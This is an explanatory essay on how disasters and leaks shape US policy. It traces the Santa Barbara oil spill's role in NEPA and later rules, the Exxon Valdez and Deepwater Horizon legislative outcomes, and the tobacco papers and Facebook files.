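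The wind kept the slick offshore for about a week, until a storm on 4 February drove it onto the beaches and into Santa Barbara harbour, where it blackened some 800 boats. The oil eventually covered more than a hundred miles of shore. It killed at least 3,686 birds, and television viewers across the country watched some of them dying while volunteers spread straw on the sand. On 5 February, with three networks and more than 50 reporters present, Union's president, Fred Hartley, told a Senate subcommittee that he didn't like to call the spill a disaster because it had killed no people. President Nixon visited in March and said that it had "touched the conscience of the American people".

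The spill closely fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Union at first told the Coast Guard that no oil was escaping, but a rig worker anonymously called the local newspaper the next day, so the company had little time to settle on a story. A later accident suggests how much the pictures mattered. In February 1970, a Chevron platform in the Gulf of Mexico caught fire and then spilled about 12,000 barrels of oil. The Oil and Gas Journal called this the largest oil spill in American history, which is true only if the lowest estimates for Santa Barbara are right. But the wind kept Chevron's oil off the Louisiana coast, and the spill is now much less famous than Santa Barbara's.

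### Residents who were already organised

Hotel owners, fishermen and people with houses on the beach in Santa Barbara each had a lot to lose and lived close enough together to organise, unlike the diffuse public Olson describes. Some had organised against oil development before. In the 1950s the city had obtained a 16-mile-long zone in state waters where nobody could drill, and in November 1968 local voters had blocked an onshore oil plant at nearby Carpinteria. A group called Get Oil Out! formed on the day of the blowout.

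The residents also had technical help. Harvey Molotch, a sociologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied their campaign. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *The People of Santa Barbara*, he describes how officials of a local research firm with experience in marine technology began their own studies of how much oil was leaking. Culpepper found that legislators defer to firms partly because only the firms understand the subject, but in this case some of the oil companies' opponents could check the numbers.

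In *Events, dear boy, events*, a commentary on Molotch's work, Hudson (2018) stresses that the oil landed on the beaches of well-connected people who thought they could influence those in power. They did get senators, television crews and a president to come. But the county also depended partly on oil and gas, which a 1967 survey credited with about a third of the income generated there, compared with 13 per cent for tourism.

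### The National Environmental Policy Act

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, and consider alternatives, before approving them. Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970, eleven months after the blowout. Senator Henry Jackson had introduced the Senate bill on 18 February 1969, while oil was still coming ashore. A similar House bill had appeared one day earlier, according to *NEPA* (1972), a law journal article.

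The bill had origins before the spill, although those dates suggest that the spill caused the law. The Senate Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs' report on the bill, *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1969), describes it as substantially the same as one that Jackson had co-sponsored in December 1967. In July 1968, members of both houses and five cabinet secretaries met to discuss a national environmental policy. Some of the ideas dated back to a 1959 bill. By late 1968, congressional researchers had counted more than 100 environmental bills.

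When Jackson introduced the bill, he cited Santa Barbara as a disaster that had caused an outcry but no comprehensive programme, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Addressing the Quiet Crisis*. The committee's report put the blowout first in a list of federal actions and failures that had angered the public. The list also included a proposed airport near the Everglades, pesticides, badly sited power plants and highways.

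The spill may have had more effect on what the bill contained. Jackson's first version paid for research and set up a council to advise the president, but did not require anyone to review individual projects. At the committee's only hearing, on 16 April, the political scientist Lynton Caldwell argued that a statement of good intentions would achieve little, and that the law needed an "action-forcing mechanism". By July the committee had added one, which became the environmental impact statement. Santa Barbara was a very good argument for it, because witnesses repeatedly pointed out that the government had promised before the blowout that it had considered the environment and taken precautions. But Caldwell had been advising the committee since 1968, so he might well have proposed the same thing without a spill.

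Hardly anyone in Congress noticed the new clause. The Senate passed the bill on 10 July, the day Jackson brought it to the floor, after a debate that was mostly about the council. The Nixon administration had first opposed the bill because the president already had his own environmental council. Russell Train, a senior Interior official, helped persuade the White House to drop its opposition, partly by arguing that the bill would pass overwhelmingly anyway. In the House, the chairman of the public works committee, a longtime champion of road building, asked whether the new council would involve itself in individual projects. The bill's managers assured him that it would not. That was true, but agencies would have to review their own projects.

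NEPA combined a popular cause with a little quiet politics. Public concern made the bill hard to oppose, while its most demanding part passed almost unexamined. This time the expert who helped shape the text was a professor who wanted stricter rules, and a conservation foundation paid for his work with the committee. The spill was one cause of the public concern and probably made the vote quicker and more lopsided, but Congress might well have passed some version of NEPA without it.

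According to *The National Environmental Policy Act* (2011), the act directly binds only federal agencies, though many people confuse it with laws on clean air and water. An agency may approve a drilling project even if it finds that the project would do harm.

### Who pays for a spill

The Water Quality Improvement Act of April 1970 dealt with oil more directly. It made owners of ships and oil facilities pay the federal government's clean-up costs without the government having to prove fault. An owner could avoid paying by showing that the sole cause was an act of God, an act of war, the government's own negligence or a third party's act.

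Work on this law, too, had begun before the blowout. The wreck of the tanker Torrey Canyon off Cornwall in March 1967 had alarmed legislators, and water pollution bills were already pending. Tankers still dominated the debate in the autumn of 1969. In November, Muskie drew both houses' attention to the Torrey Canyon settlement, in which Britain and France received $7.2 million after suing for $22 million (Congressional Record, *Oil Pollution Settlement*, 1969).

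British insurers and the shipping industry lobbied for low limits on what shipowners would have to pay. Muskie answered them in a speech in the Congressional Record (1969) for 8 October. He estimated that cleaning up the oil from a tanker of 200,000 gross tons would cost $23.6 million, assuming the same cost per ton as for the Torrey Canyon. The table applies the terms of the two bills and the final act, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-224* (1970), to his example, assuming that ordinary negligence caused the wreck.

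| | House bill | Senate bill | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for a ship | $100 a ton or $10 million, whichever is less | $125 a ton or $14 million, whichever is less | $100 a ton or $14 million, whichever is less |
| When the limit disappears | Never | If the owner was negligent | If the owner was wilfully negligent or guilty of wilful misconduct |
| Left for the government to pay | $13.6 million | Nothing | $9.6 million |

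The insurers had argued that they could not cover larger sums. Allan Mendelsohn, a former government negotiator on maritime treaties, wrote to Muskie that their stated capacity seemed to shrink each time they testified. He added that aviation insurers had made the same argument before 1966, when the limit for deaths in international air crashes rose from $8,300 to $75,000, but had then covered the higher amount almost immediately. Congress still dropped the Senate's negligence rule. The industry could not stop the law, but the final text was much more favorable to it than the Senate's version.

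The act would have done little for Santa Barbara. It covered only the federal government's clean-up costs and capped an oil facility's liability for them at $8 million. A hotel owner or fisherman would still have had to sue under older law. The act also defined an offshore facility as one in the navigable waters of the United States, which may well have excluded a platform six miles from land.

The Interior Department had already dealt with such platforms, and much faster. On 17 February 1969, less than three weeks after the blowout, Secretary Walter Hickel announced that companies with federal leases would be liable without limit for any spill. Other oil companies protested that this was a new rule and could not apply to leases they had already bought. Hickel replied that he was only clarifying an old rule. The department later narrowed the rule that made companies liable to third parties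 without proof of fault.

New drilling rules for the channel followed in March. Operators expected them to raise drilling costs by about 15 per cent, but called them workable. They objected more to the rules that Hickel proposed in May for the whole continental shelf, which reduced local officials' discretion and made companies disclose more of their geological data. He adopted stricter rules in August. These changes addressed the accident more directly than either of the famous statutes, and they are the easiest federal measures to attribute to the spill. After the blowout, Hickel ordered the safety review that produced them, and he already had the legal power to act on it.

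Enforcing the rules was harder. The department had four inspectors for its whole Pacific region. After the Chevron fire in 1970, federal officials found that 137 of the company's wells in the Gulf lacked safety valves that the rules already required, and a grand jury indicted Chevron that May.

### California's leases and Earth Day

California's State Lands Commission, which controls the seabed within three miles of shore, stopped new drilling and cancelled the bidding for new leases while it reviewed its standards. It has granted no new offshore lease since 1969, even though the review ended. The halt came straight after the blowout and did not depend on a bill that was already in progress, so there is a strong case that the spill caused it.

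The halt lasted partly because an oil company now had to persuade the commission to make an exception, much as drug firms had needed the FDA's approval since 1962. In 2009 the commissioners voted two to one against a company's proposal to drill sideways into state waters from an existing platform further out. The halt did not close existing wells in state waters.

Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin began planning Earth Day, a day of teaching and protest, after the spill, and about 20 million people took part on 22 April 1970. Santa Barbara had held an Environmental Rights Day on the first anniversary of the blowout. Denis Hayes, who was helping Nelson organise Earth Day, recalled the audience there as the first giant crowd he had addressed that felt passionately about the environment. The spill probably prompted Nelson's plan, but it cannot by itself explain the turnout. Nelson had been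 introducing environmental bills for years, and public concern had been growing since Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, *Silent Spring*, came out in 1962. A fire on the polluted Cuyahoga River in Cleveland in June 1969 added to that concern.

### Molotch's pessimistic account

Molotch (1970), in *Oil in Santa Barbara and Power in America*, was much more pessimistic about what the residents had achieved. He argued that the spill revealed who holds power in the United States, and that existing institutions worked to undermine dissent and left little chance of real change. The residents expected the federal government to side with them once it saw the damage, but found its agencies and experts aligned with the oil companies. Molotch thought this experience moved some of them to the political left, and that they were responding to how the system actually worked.

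A good deal of evidence supports him. The Interior Department earned money from the leases it was supposed to police, which local officials called a conflict of interest. Hickel first suspended drilling on 3 February, but work resumed within hours, after his officials held a closed meeting with the companies and did not invite local officials. In May, the department testified against a Senate bill to ban drilling on federal leases in the channel, saying its own studies and new rules would be enough.

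Hickel stopped all drilling and production in the channel's federal waters on 7 February, but he relaxed the ban in stages. He soon let Phillips Petroleum produce for five days to protect its wells, and let Union pump in the hope of relieving the pressure behind the leak. On 1 April he allowed drilling on five leases. In August the department approved a new platform for Sun Oil next to Platform A. Protesters in boats tried to block it, but the Supreme Court rejected their appeal, and the platform was in place by late November. That autumn Hickel approved full production on Union's lease.

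Molotch calls this a "creeping event", one that people arrange to happen so gradually that it provokes little reaction. It is roughly the opposite of a focusing event such as a blowout, which happens all at once and in full view. After a blowout, for example, permission to drill can return one lease at a time.

The strongest argument for resuming production came from a panel of scientists that Nixon had appointed. McCulloh's *Geology of Santa Barbara Spill* summarises the panel's advice, which was to pump out the reservoir as fast as possible so that less oil would seep from the sea floor. Union wanted this too, so residents were understandably suspicious. An early attempt to relieve the pressure by pumping from five wells had also made the leak worse. But the panel's reasoning was sound in principle, and the companies' profits don't show that the panel gave the advice to benefit them.

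Molotch also published in January 1970, the month NEPA took effect, so he could not have known how residents would use the new laws. Fifty years after the spill, Flacks (2019) found in *Corporate versus Community Power* that Santa Barbara County had had "surprising success" in regulating and reducing oil development. He credited grassroots protest, lasting organisations, and state agencies and laws that gave residents a recognised role in approving projects. Flacks had helped to found Students for a Democratic Society, a leading group of the 1960s New Left, so he was unlikely to flatter American institutions. He thinks the county's long fight with the oil industry may hold lessons for other communities, even though the county is relatively affluent.

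### The leases and the later bans

Most of the public's gains were procedural. Agencies had to study a project before approving it, and residents could object or sue if the study was poor. NEPA created the Council on Environmental Quality, and in 1972 California's voters set up a commission with power over building and drilling along the coast. Owners became liable for at least some clean-up costs. Claimants sued for more than $1.5 billion over the blowout but settled for about $17 million.

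The companies kept their federal leases. Hickel said publicly that he was seriously considering cancelling Union's, but he never did. He enlarged an existing buffer zone off the city and said in November 1969 that he would sell no more leases in the channel, but neither step took away anything the companies already owned. The field under Platform A has produced more than 260 million barrels of oil, at least 2,600 times NOAA's figure for the blowout. Bud's Offshore Energy describes the lease as still active.

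Most of the drilling bans that people associate with Santa Barbara came much later. The federal government was selling leases off southern California again by 1976, when it offered tracts near Orange County. Congress did not bar new leasing along most of the American coast until 1981, twelve years after the spill, and it let that ban lapse in 2008. The delay suggests that the ban owed more to the people who kept campaigning than to the shock of the spill, which is close to Flacks's explanation. The ban covered only new leases, and Exxon installed two more platforms in the Santa Barbara Channel in 1989.

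## The Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon spills

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against the final text. In April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. BP's well then released about 206 million gallons of oil, some nineteen times as much as the Exxon Valdez had spilled, but Congress passed no comparable law. The amount of harm therefore does not by itself determine whether an industry gets new rules.

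### Fourteen years of failed bills

In early 1989, separate federal laws, each with its own liability limit, covered spills from ordinary ships, tankers carrying Alaskan oil, deepwater ports and offshore platforms. The clean-up fund that Congress had set up in 1970, after the Santa Barbara blowout, held $7.3 million in June 1989. By then, Exxon had spent more than $200 million on its spill in Prince William Sound.

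Congress had been trying to replace this patchwork since 1975. Walter Jones, a North Carolina Democrat who chaired the House Merchant Marine and Fisheries Committee, described the effort as a "perverse legislative hell" in a law journal article, *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones 1989). By his account, his committee approved a bill in every Congress from 1975 on. The House passed a bill in five Congresses and the Senate passed one twice, but the two houses never agreed on a text. The main obstacle was preemption. House bills usually displaced state liability laws so that shippers and insurers would face one national system, while the Senate's 1986 bill left state laws in place.

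Bad luck and timing also helped delay legislation. In 1978 the Senate passed its version ten days before the session ended, too late to negotiate with the House. In 1980 legislators attached the oil provisions to the hazardous waste bill that became known as Superfund, then dropped them. The Reagan administration opposed the idea until 1984. In 1986 Congress created an oil tax to pay for a clean-up fund, but the tax would not start until a liability law passed.

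Three large oil spills in these years failed to produce a law. The Argo Merchant leaked about 8.5 million gallons off Nantucket in December 1976, not much less than the Exxon Valdez. The Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million gallons off Brittany in 1978, and the Ixtoc I well off Mexico leaked at least 125 million starting in 1979. The Argo Merchant spill helped a bill pass the House by 322 votes to 59, but a serious accident and a finished bill are evidently not enough to get a law passed. The spills probably failed largely because wind carried most of the Argo Merchant's oil out to sea and the other two accidents happened in foreign waters.

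### What the Exxon Valdez changed

Jones introduced the bill that became the Oil Pollution Act on 16 March 1989, eight days before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, according to NOAA's *30 Years Ago*. The spill therefore didn't prompt the bill, but it may explain why the bill passed and became stricter. A series of votes shows roughly when that happened.

At first the industry kept winning votes on the provisions it disliked most. In June Jones's committee voted 26 to 16 to keep preemption of state liability laws. On 3 August, more than four months after the largest oil spill the country had seen, the Senate voted 51 to 48 to set aside an amendment requiring double hulls on large new tankers. Oil companies had strongly opposed the amendment, according to *Oil Tanker Double Hulls*, an entry in the League of Conservation Voters' scorecard. The same day, senators voted 52 to 48 against removing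 all caps on spillers' liability, according to the League's *Oil Spills Unlimited Liability*.

In November, the House voted 279 to 143 to let states keep stricter laws, and 213 to 207 to remove all limits on liability when a spill resulted from negligence. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws* attributed the industry's loss of influence to the damage in Alaska and the Bush administration's new emphasis on the environment. The House had begun to shift before the spill, conceding in 1986 that states could keep their own compensation funds. Still, it had long favoured preempting state laws, and its rejection of preemption by a wide margin, over the objection of the bill's own sponsor, is the best evidence that the spill broke the deadlock.

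Negotiators from the two houses then made little progress for months. In June 1990 Crow (1990), in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, suggested that new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might push them to act. The Mega Borg, the tanker off Galveston, had released 5.1 million gallons. A year earlier, ships had spilled oil off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and in the Houston Ship Channel within about a day of each other. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, attribute the unanimous final votes to those three spills as well as to the Exxon Valdez. Tankers kept having accidents while the bill took seventeen months to become law, a period much longer than public attention usually lasts.

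That summer the negotiators reached a deal that included the double hulls the Senate had set aside. The Senate approved it by 99 votes to 0 on 2 August, the House by 360 to 0 the next day, and President Bush signed it on 18 August 1990.

### What the Oil Pollution Act required

The act made a spiller pay for damaged property, lost profits and harm to wildlife as well as the clean-up, up to a limit that depended on the source of the oil. For a large tanker, the limit rose from $150 per gross ton to $1,200, with a minimum of $10 million. The limit for Senator Muskie's imaginary 200,000-ton tanker, $14 million under the 1970 law, was now $240 million. If the oil came from an offshore platform, the spiller had to pay all clean-up costs but no more than $75 million for other damage. None of these limits applied if the spiller had been grossly negligent, committed wilful misconduct or broken a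 federal safety rule.

New tankers in American waters had to have double hulls. A National Academy of Sciences study concluded in 1999 that the second hull gave extra protection, though opponents had argued that water between the hulls could make a damaged ship unstable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills*, older ships followed a timetable based on age and size. Most single-hull tankers could keep operating until some point before January 2010, and a few until 2015.

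A tax of five cents a barrel would build a trust fund of $1 billion. Victims could claim from it when nobody knew who had spilled the oil, when the spiller had reached the liability limit, or when a settlement was taking too long. States could still impose stricter liability than the federal law did.

Some provisions were specific to the accident. The act ordered a navigation light for Bligh Reef, which the ship had hit, and barred from Prince William Sound any tanker that had spilled more than a million gallons after 22 March 1989. It also set up citizens' councils in Alaska to monitor the oil terminals and tankers. According to the summary in Voteview's *Key Vote 101st Congress > House > Vote 671*, the companies' emergency plans are valid only while they help fund these councils. The councils partly address Marver Bernstein's worry that regulators end up alone with the industry, because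 they give local people paid staff who continue monitoring after reporters leave.

The industry won some points in the negotiations. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Conferees Agree on Oil Spill Liability Measure for U.S* (1990) reported that owners of the oil escaped joint liability with the owners of the ship. Negotiators replaced the House's rule on ordinary negligence, which had passed by six votes, with the weaker rule on gross negligence. Offshore drillers also got their $75 million cap. In Mulkern's *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (2010), Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute said that Bush had threatened to veto a bill without the cap, and that small operators had lobbied for the cap more than the large companies had.

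The American Petroleum Institute, the main oil trade group, supported the final version of the act, but it seems to have been accepting a law it could no longer stop. In November 1989 it had urged Bush to veto the House's bill, and in August 1990 it was still warning that state laws could expose companies to unlimited liability. People who had worked on the act nonetheless told Mulkern in 2010 that industry and environmentalists had been more or less united behind it.

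Inflation then reduced the real value of the $75 million cap every year. The act required the president to raise the limits for inflation at least every three years, but no administration did so before 2006, when Congress raised the limits for ships. The limit for offshore platforms stayed at $75 million until 2014.

### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon well leaked for 84 days, according to *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (Ramseur, 2012). BP put its total costs at about $41 billion. The harm also lasted. *Marine life dramatically declined in Gulf of Mexico* (PBS News, 2026) reports on a study that found that fish numbers in the deeper Gulf fell steeply in the years after the spill.

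Ramseur (2010) counted at least 63 congressional hearings and more than 150 legislative proposals on the spill by that autumn. On 30 July the House passed the CLEAR Act by 209 votes to 193, largely on party lines. The act would have abolished the cap on damages, required outside experts to certify critical equipment and broken up the agency that supervised offshore drilling. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had a similar bill, but he announced on 3 August that the Senate would not vote before its summer recess. The Senate never voted on the House's bill.

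| | Exxon Valdez | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Oil spilled | Almost 11 million gallons | About 206 million gallons |
| Deaths in the accident | None | 11 |
| Time left in that Congress | 21 months | 8 months |
| House passed a bill after | 230 days, by 375 to 5 | 101 days, by 209 to 193 |
| Final Senate vote | 99 to 0 | None |

A few laws did mention the spill, but *Oil Spills in US Coastal Waters* (2013) concludes that those passed in 2010 mostly dealt with short-term matters and would have no lasting effect on how the country governs oil spills. In 2012 the RESTORE Act directed 80 per cent of certain water pollution penalties from the spill to a fund for the Gulf states. In Wilson's scheme this is closer to client politics than to safety regulation, because the act gave a few states a lot of money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere and did not require oil companies to change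 how they drilled.

### Why the Senate did not act

By 1989, legislators had argued about the same few points for fourteen years, so they knew what a compromise would have to settle. The 2010 bills started new arguments. The House added a tax on the industry to pay for conservation projects across the country, and Reid combined his oil provisions with clean energy measures, which gave opponents more to object to. The common explanation that Congress had a bill ready in 1989 but not in 2010 is only partly right. Nick Rahall, the chairman of the House Natural Resources Committee, had introduced the CLEAR Act in September 2009 as a reform of energy leasing, and abolishing a liability cap takes very little drafting.

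The calendar probably mattered more. A bill dies when a Congress ends, and the Deepwater Horizon exploded only 258 days before that happened. The same interval after the Exxon Valdez ran aground would have ended in early December 1989, when both houses had passed bills but had not agreed on one. On the 2010 timetable, then, the Oil Pollution Act might well have failed for the eighth Congress in a row. A deadline could have made people hurry, of course. Duncan Smith, a Republican lawyer who worked on the act, told Mulkern that it took eighteen months because that was the time available. (He also expected Congress to pass an oil spill law in 2010.)

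The Senate also had a crowded agenda in the summer of 2010, including financial reform and a Supreme Court nomination. That helps explain why Reid put off the vote in August, but not why the Senate still hadn't voted by the end of the year. Republicans won control of the House in November, so the majority that had passed the CLEAR Act could not pass it again in the next Congress.

Party polarisation is harder to measure, because the unanimous votes of 1990 hide earlier disagreements. Congress had split almost evenly on double hulls and on unlimited liability, but the legislators who lost those arguments still voted for the final bill. Bush, a Republican who wanted an environmental record to campaign on, also had reason to persuade his party to support it. In 2010, a few months after the largest spill in American waters, Republicans publicly defended a cap on oil companies' liability. Taylor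 found this remarkable and guessed that their pollsters had told them voters agreed.

The Democrats had 57 senators and needed 60 votes to end a filibuster, but some of their senators from oil-producing states opposed Reid's bill. In the House, Gene Green of Texas, a Democrat who voted no, had estimated that about 30 members of his party were against the CLEAR Act, according to *US House Passes Offshore Drilling Bill, Senate Fate Uncertain*. They argued that unlimited liability would drive out smaller companies and destroy jobs. The spill hurt fishermen and hotel owners along the Gulf, but many of their neighbours worked in the oil industry, and President Obama's temporary ban on deepwater drilling directly threatened those jobs.

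Alaska depends heavily on oil as well, yet its only congressman, Don Young, had sponsored the original bill in 1975 and was still pressing for one in 1989. The likely reason is that the Oil Pollution Act put most of its costs on ships, and requiring double hulls does not close any oil fields. The act was gentler on offshore drillers. League of Conservation Voters records show that the Senate insisted they pay clean-up costs without limit, but the final act protected them from most other claims. Congress therefore declined in both 1990 and 2010 to make offshore drillers pay for all the damage they caused, and the two outcomes are more alike than the votes suggest.

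The last explanation is that BP's money removed the pressure for a law. In June 2010 BP agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims and promised to pay all legitimate claims regardless of the cap. By May 2011 individuals and businesses had been awarded over $4 billion, more than fifty times the cap, according to the Congressional Research Service. People who expect a cheque have less reason to campaign for a change in the law. But the House passed its bill six weeks after BP agreed to the fund, and there is little direct evidence that the payments changed any senator's mind. Exxon was also paying for its clean-up in 1989, and Congress still passed a law the following year. The stronger argument is that BP's promise made the cap look irrelevant, although a smaller company might be unable or unwilling to make the same promise after the next blowout.

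We can't tell from two cases how much each of these causes mattered, especially since so many of them would have had the same effect. Most plausibly, oil-state Democrats and united Republican opposition left Reid short of votes, and the election came before anyone could negotiate a smaller bill. Deepwater Horizon spilled 195 million more gallons of oil than the Exxon Valdez, but that was not enough to overcome these obstacles.

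### What the Interior Department changed, and changed back

The Interior Department could act without Congress, as it had after the Santa Barbara spill. One of its agencies, the Minerals Management Service, had a conflict of interest because it both sold offshore leases and regulated their safety. In May 2010 Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split up. By October 2011 one new bureau managed leasing and another enforced safety rules.

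In April 2016, six years after the explosion, the safety bureau issued a well control rule. It set stricter standards for blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, like the one that failed on BP's well. The Trump administration loosened the rule in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of the requirements in 2023.

The break-up of the agency has not lasted either. In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the two bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). People who had investigated the regulators after the 2010 spill warned that this could weaken safety oversight. The following month the department proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). The CLEAR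 Act would have written the break-up into law, so that a secretary could not have reversed it by order.

The Oil Pollution Act has lasted better, though Congress let its oil tax lapse from 1995 to 2006 and again at the end of 2025. The trust fund held $9.6 billion in late 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), so it can probably last some years without the tax unless there is another very large spill.

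## Disclosure of internal documents: the tobacco papers and the Facebook files

Leaked company documents may show that a company knew about a harm already familiar to the public, whereas a tanker hitting a reef alerts the public to a new one. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, thirty years before a paralegal's copies of internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson reached the press. Many parents were already worried about Instagram in 2021, when Frances Haugen, an employee of its owner Facebook (now called Meta), copied the company's research on teenagers. In both cases, state governments won a settlement worth billions of dollars within five years of the leak, while Congress acted much more slowly.

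### How a document leads to a lawsuit

A firm whose product is under suspicion can usually say that the evidence is uncertain, and this is hard to rebut while only the firm knows what its scientists have found. A leaked memo makes it much harder for the firm to plead ignorance, even though it doesn't settle the science. It also weakens the deference to managers that Culpepper described, because a senator can quote the firm's own experts against its managers.

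Documents also attach blame to particular people, because a memo has an author, a date and recipients, and anyone can compare it with what those people told the public. After an oil spill, by contrast, a company may be able to blame a careless crew. In August 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits*, a judge ordered Meta to give the lawyers suing it "collaborator" and "viewer" data for dozens of trial exhibits, which should help to establish who worked on a file and who opened it.

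Proof of what a company knew can also change what a lawsuit has to show. A smoker who sues over lung cancer must show that cigarettes caused it, and the company can reply that smokers know the risk and choose to take it. Before 1994, American cigarette makers had never paid damages to a smoker. A state that sues for deception can focus on the difference between what the company knew and what it told people. Once a suit is under way, each side must give the other its relevant documents, a stage called discovery in American law. A few thousand leaked pages help lawyers decide which documents to request, and the documents they receive may support further suits.

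Courts have another advantage for a diffuse public, most of whose members have too little at stake to pay for a lawsuit. A private lawyer who will keep a share of the damages has enough at stake to do so, and an attorney general can sue without asking a legislature to vote. Fading public attention also matters less, because a judge keeps hearing a case after most reporters stop covering it.

### The Brown & Williamson papers

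In 1988 a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, hired Merrell Williams as a paralegal to sort Brown & Williamson's internal papers for smokers' lawsuits. Williams smuggled some of them out, copied them and returned the originals. The firm laid him off in 1992, and the next year Brown & Williamson got a court order barring him from sharing what he had taken. In 1994 he nevertheless gave copies to Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer who was working with the state's attorney general, Michael Moore, on a plan to make the industry repay the cost of treating sick smokers.

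The papers came out at a bad time for the industry. On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. On 7 May the New York Times published a story based on the Brown & Williamson papers. Five days later a box holding about 4,000 pages arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who had long campaigned against smoking. The sender's name on the box was "Mr. Butts", a talking cigarette in the comic strip Doonesbury.

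The best-known document is a July 1963 memo by Addison Yeaman, the company's top lawyer, who wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." Other papers described nicotine research that the company's British parent, British American Tobacco (BAT), had funded in the early 1960s. They also described later efforts by lawyers to keep damaging research away from American courts.

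Brown & Williamson argued that the papers were stolen and were protected by legal privilege, which keeps a lawyer's advice to a client confidential. In 1995 a California judge refused to make the university hand them over. That July, the university's library put them on the internet, and Glantz and his colleagues analysed them in the Journal of the American Medical Association.

In 1996 the FDA used the tobacco industry's own documents to claim authority over cigarettes. American law defines a drug partly by whether its maker intends it to affect the body, and the agency cited the documents as proof of that intent.

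### The Minnesota release

Moore filed Mississippi's lawsuit on 23 May 1994, 16 days after the New York Times story. He had been preparing it since the previous year, so the papers strengthened the case but did not cause it. Minnesota sued in August with the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, and its lawyers sought the industry's files on a scale nobody had attempted before. The companies tried to withhold tens of thousands of documents as privileged. The judge ordered many of them released, on the ground that privilege does not cover advice used to further a fraud. The companies settled in May 1998, just before the jury was due to begin deliberating.

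Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, insisted that the public should see the files as well. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* describes how the settlement made the companies release millions of pages, which went to depositories in Minnesota and Guildford, England. In November 1998 the companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 other states, which required them to put the documents online and keep adding to them until 2010. Lawsuits have now made more than 47 million pages public, according to *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*. The box that Glantz received held less than 0.01% of that total.

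Researchers kept making discoveries in the archive for years. *The “Ultimate Prize” for Big Tobacco* discusses a study in which Lee and Collin used BAT's papers to uncover signs of large-scale cigarette smuggling into China, which BAT staff called "transit" trade. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute* describes how Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, sent a 772-page book on nicotine to scientists who were writing a report for the FDA. The book disclosed that Philip Morris had partly funded it, but not that the company's lawyers and managers had revised chapters.

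Japan Tobacco had faced only 24 lawsuits by May 2008, compared with 3,329 against BAT by the end of 2007, and it did not sign the Master Settlement Agreement. Outsiders therefore know much less about what it did. This difference probably has more to do with where the firms operated and who sued them than with how they behaved.

### Why Congress took until 2009

In June 1997 the largest cigarette makers offered to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept FDA regulation if Congress limited future lawsuits against them. Senator John McCain's 1998 bill was based on this deal, but it required the companies to pay more and gave them less protection from lawsuits. They withdrew their support in April and spent about $40 million on advertisements calling the bill a tax on working people. On 17 June, 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 needed, and the bill failed.

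The vote came less than six weeks after the Minnesota settlement, when the industry's reputation had rarely been worse. Public anger evidently could not stop a well-funded minority of senators from blocking the bill, especially once the companies had shifted the debate from deception to taxes. The Swiss business associations that defeated the inheritance tax used much the same tactic.

The agreement the states reached that November was worth about $206 billion over 25 years and restricted cigarette marketing, but the states could not give a federal agency new powers. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never intended the FDA to regulate tobacco, so the documents' strong evidence of the companies' intentions did not matter.

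Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, fifteen years after the leak. The immediate reasons were large Democratic majorities, a new president who supported the bill, and the backing of Philip Morris, whose competitors complained that limits on advertising would protect its market lead. The law forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes or cut their nicotine to zero. The documents did influence the law's text. Its opening findings cite a 2006 ruling by a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, who relied heavily on the documents in deciding that the companies had defrauded the public.

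### The Facebook files

Haugen was a product manager who had worked on "civic integrity", Facebook's effort to deal with political misinformation and abuse. CNN's *Facebook whistleblower testifies company ‘is operating in the shadows’* reports that she released tens of thousands of pages of internal research and other documents. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. The stories covered many subjects, but the research on teenage girls drew much of the attention in Congress.

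Facebook's researchers had asked teenagers whether they had various problems, and then whether Instagram made each problem better or worse. According to Science News Explores' *Did Facebook put Instagram profits ahead of teen safety?*, nearly a third of the girls with body-image problems said Instagram had made them feel worse. So did one in six of those with eating or sleeping problems, and one in eight of those who had thought about suicide.

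On 30 September Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of global safety, told a Senate committee that the company's internal studies of Instagram were "not causal research", and that for most problems more teenagers thought Instagram had helped than hurt. Michigan Public (2021) quotes her as saying that the company strongly disagreed with how reporters had characterised its work. Facebook had by then paused its plans for Instagram Kids, a version for children under 13.

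Haugen testified on 5 October. Asked who was responsible, she said "the buck stops with Mark", meaning the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (BBC, 2021). The hearing had many of the things that help a diffuse public: an insider who could explain the evidence, a named villain, and victims whom both parties wanted to protect.

### Laws abroad and bills at home

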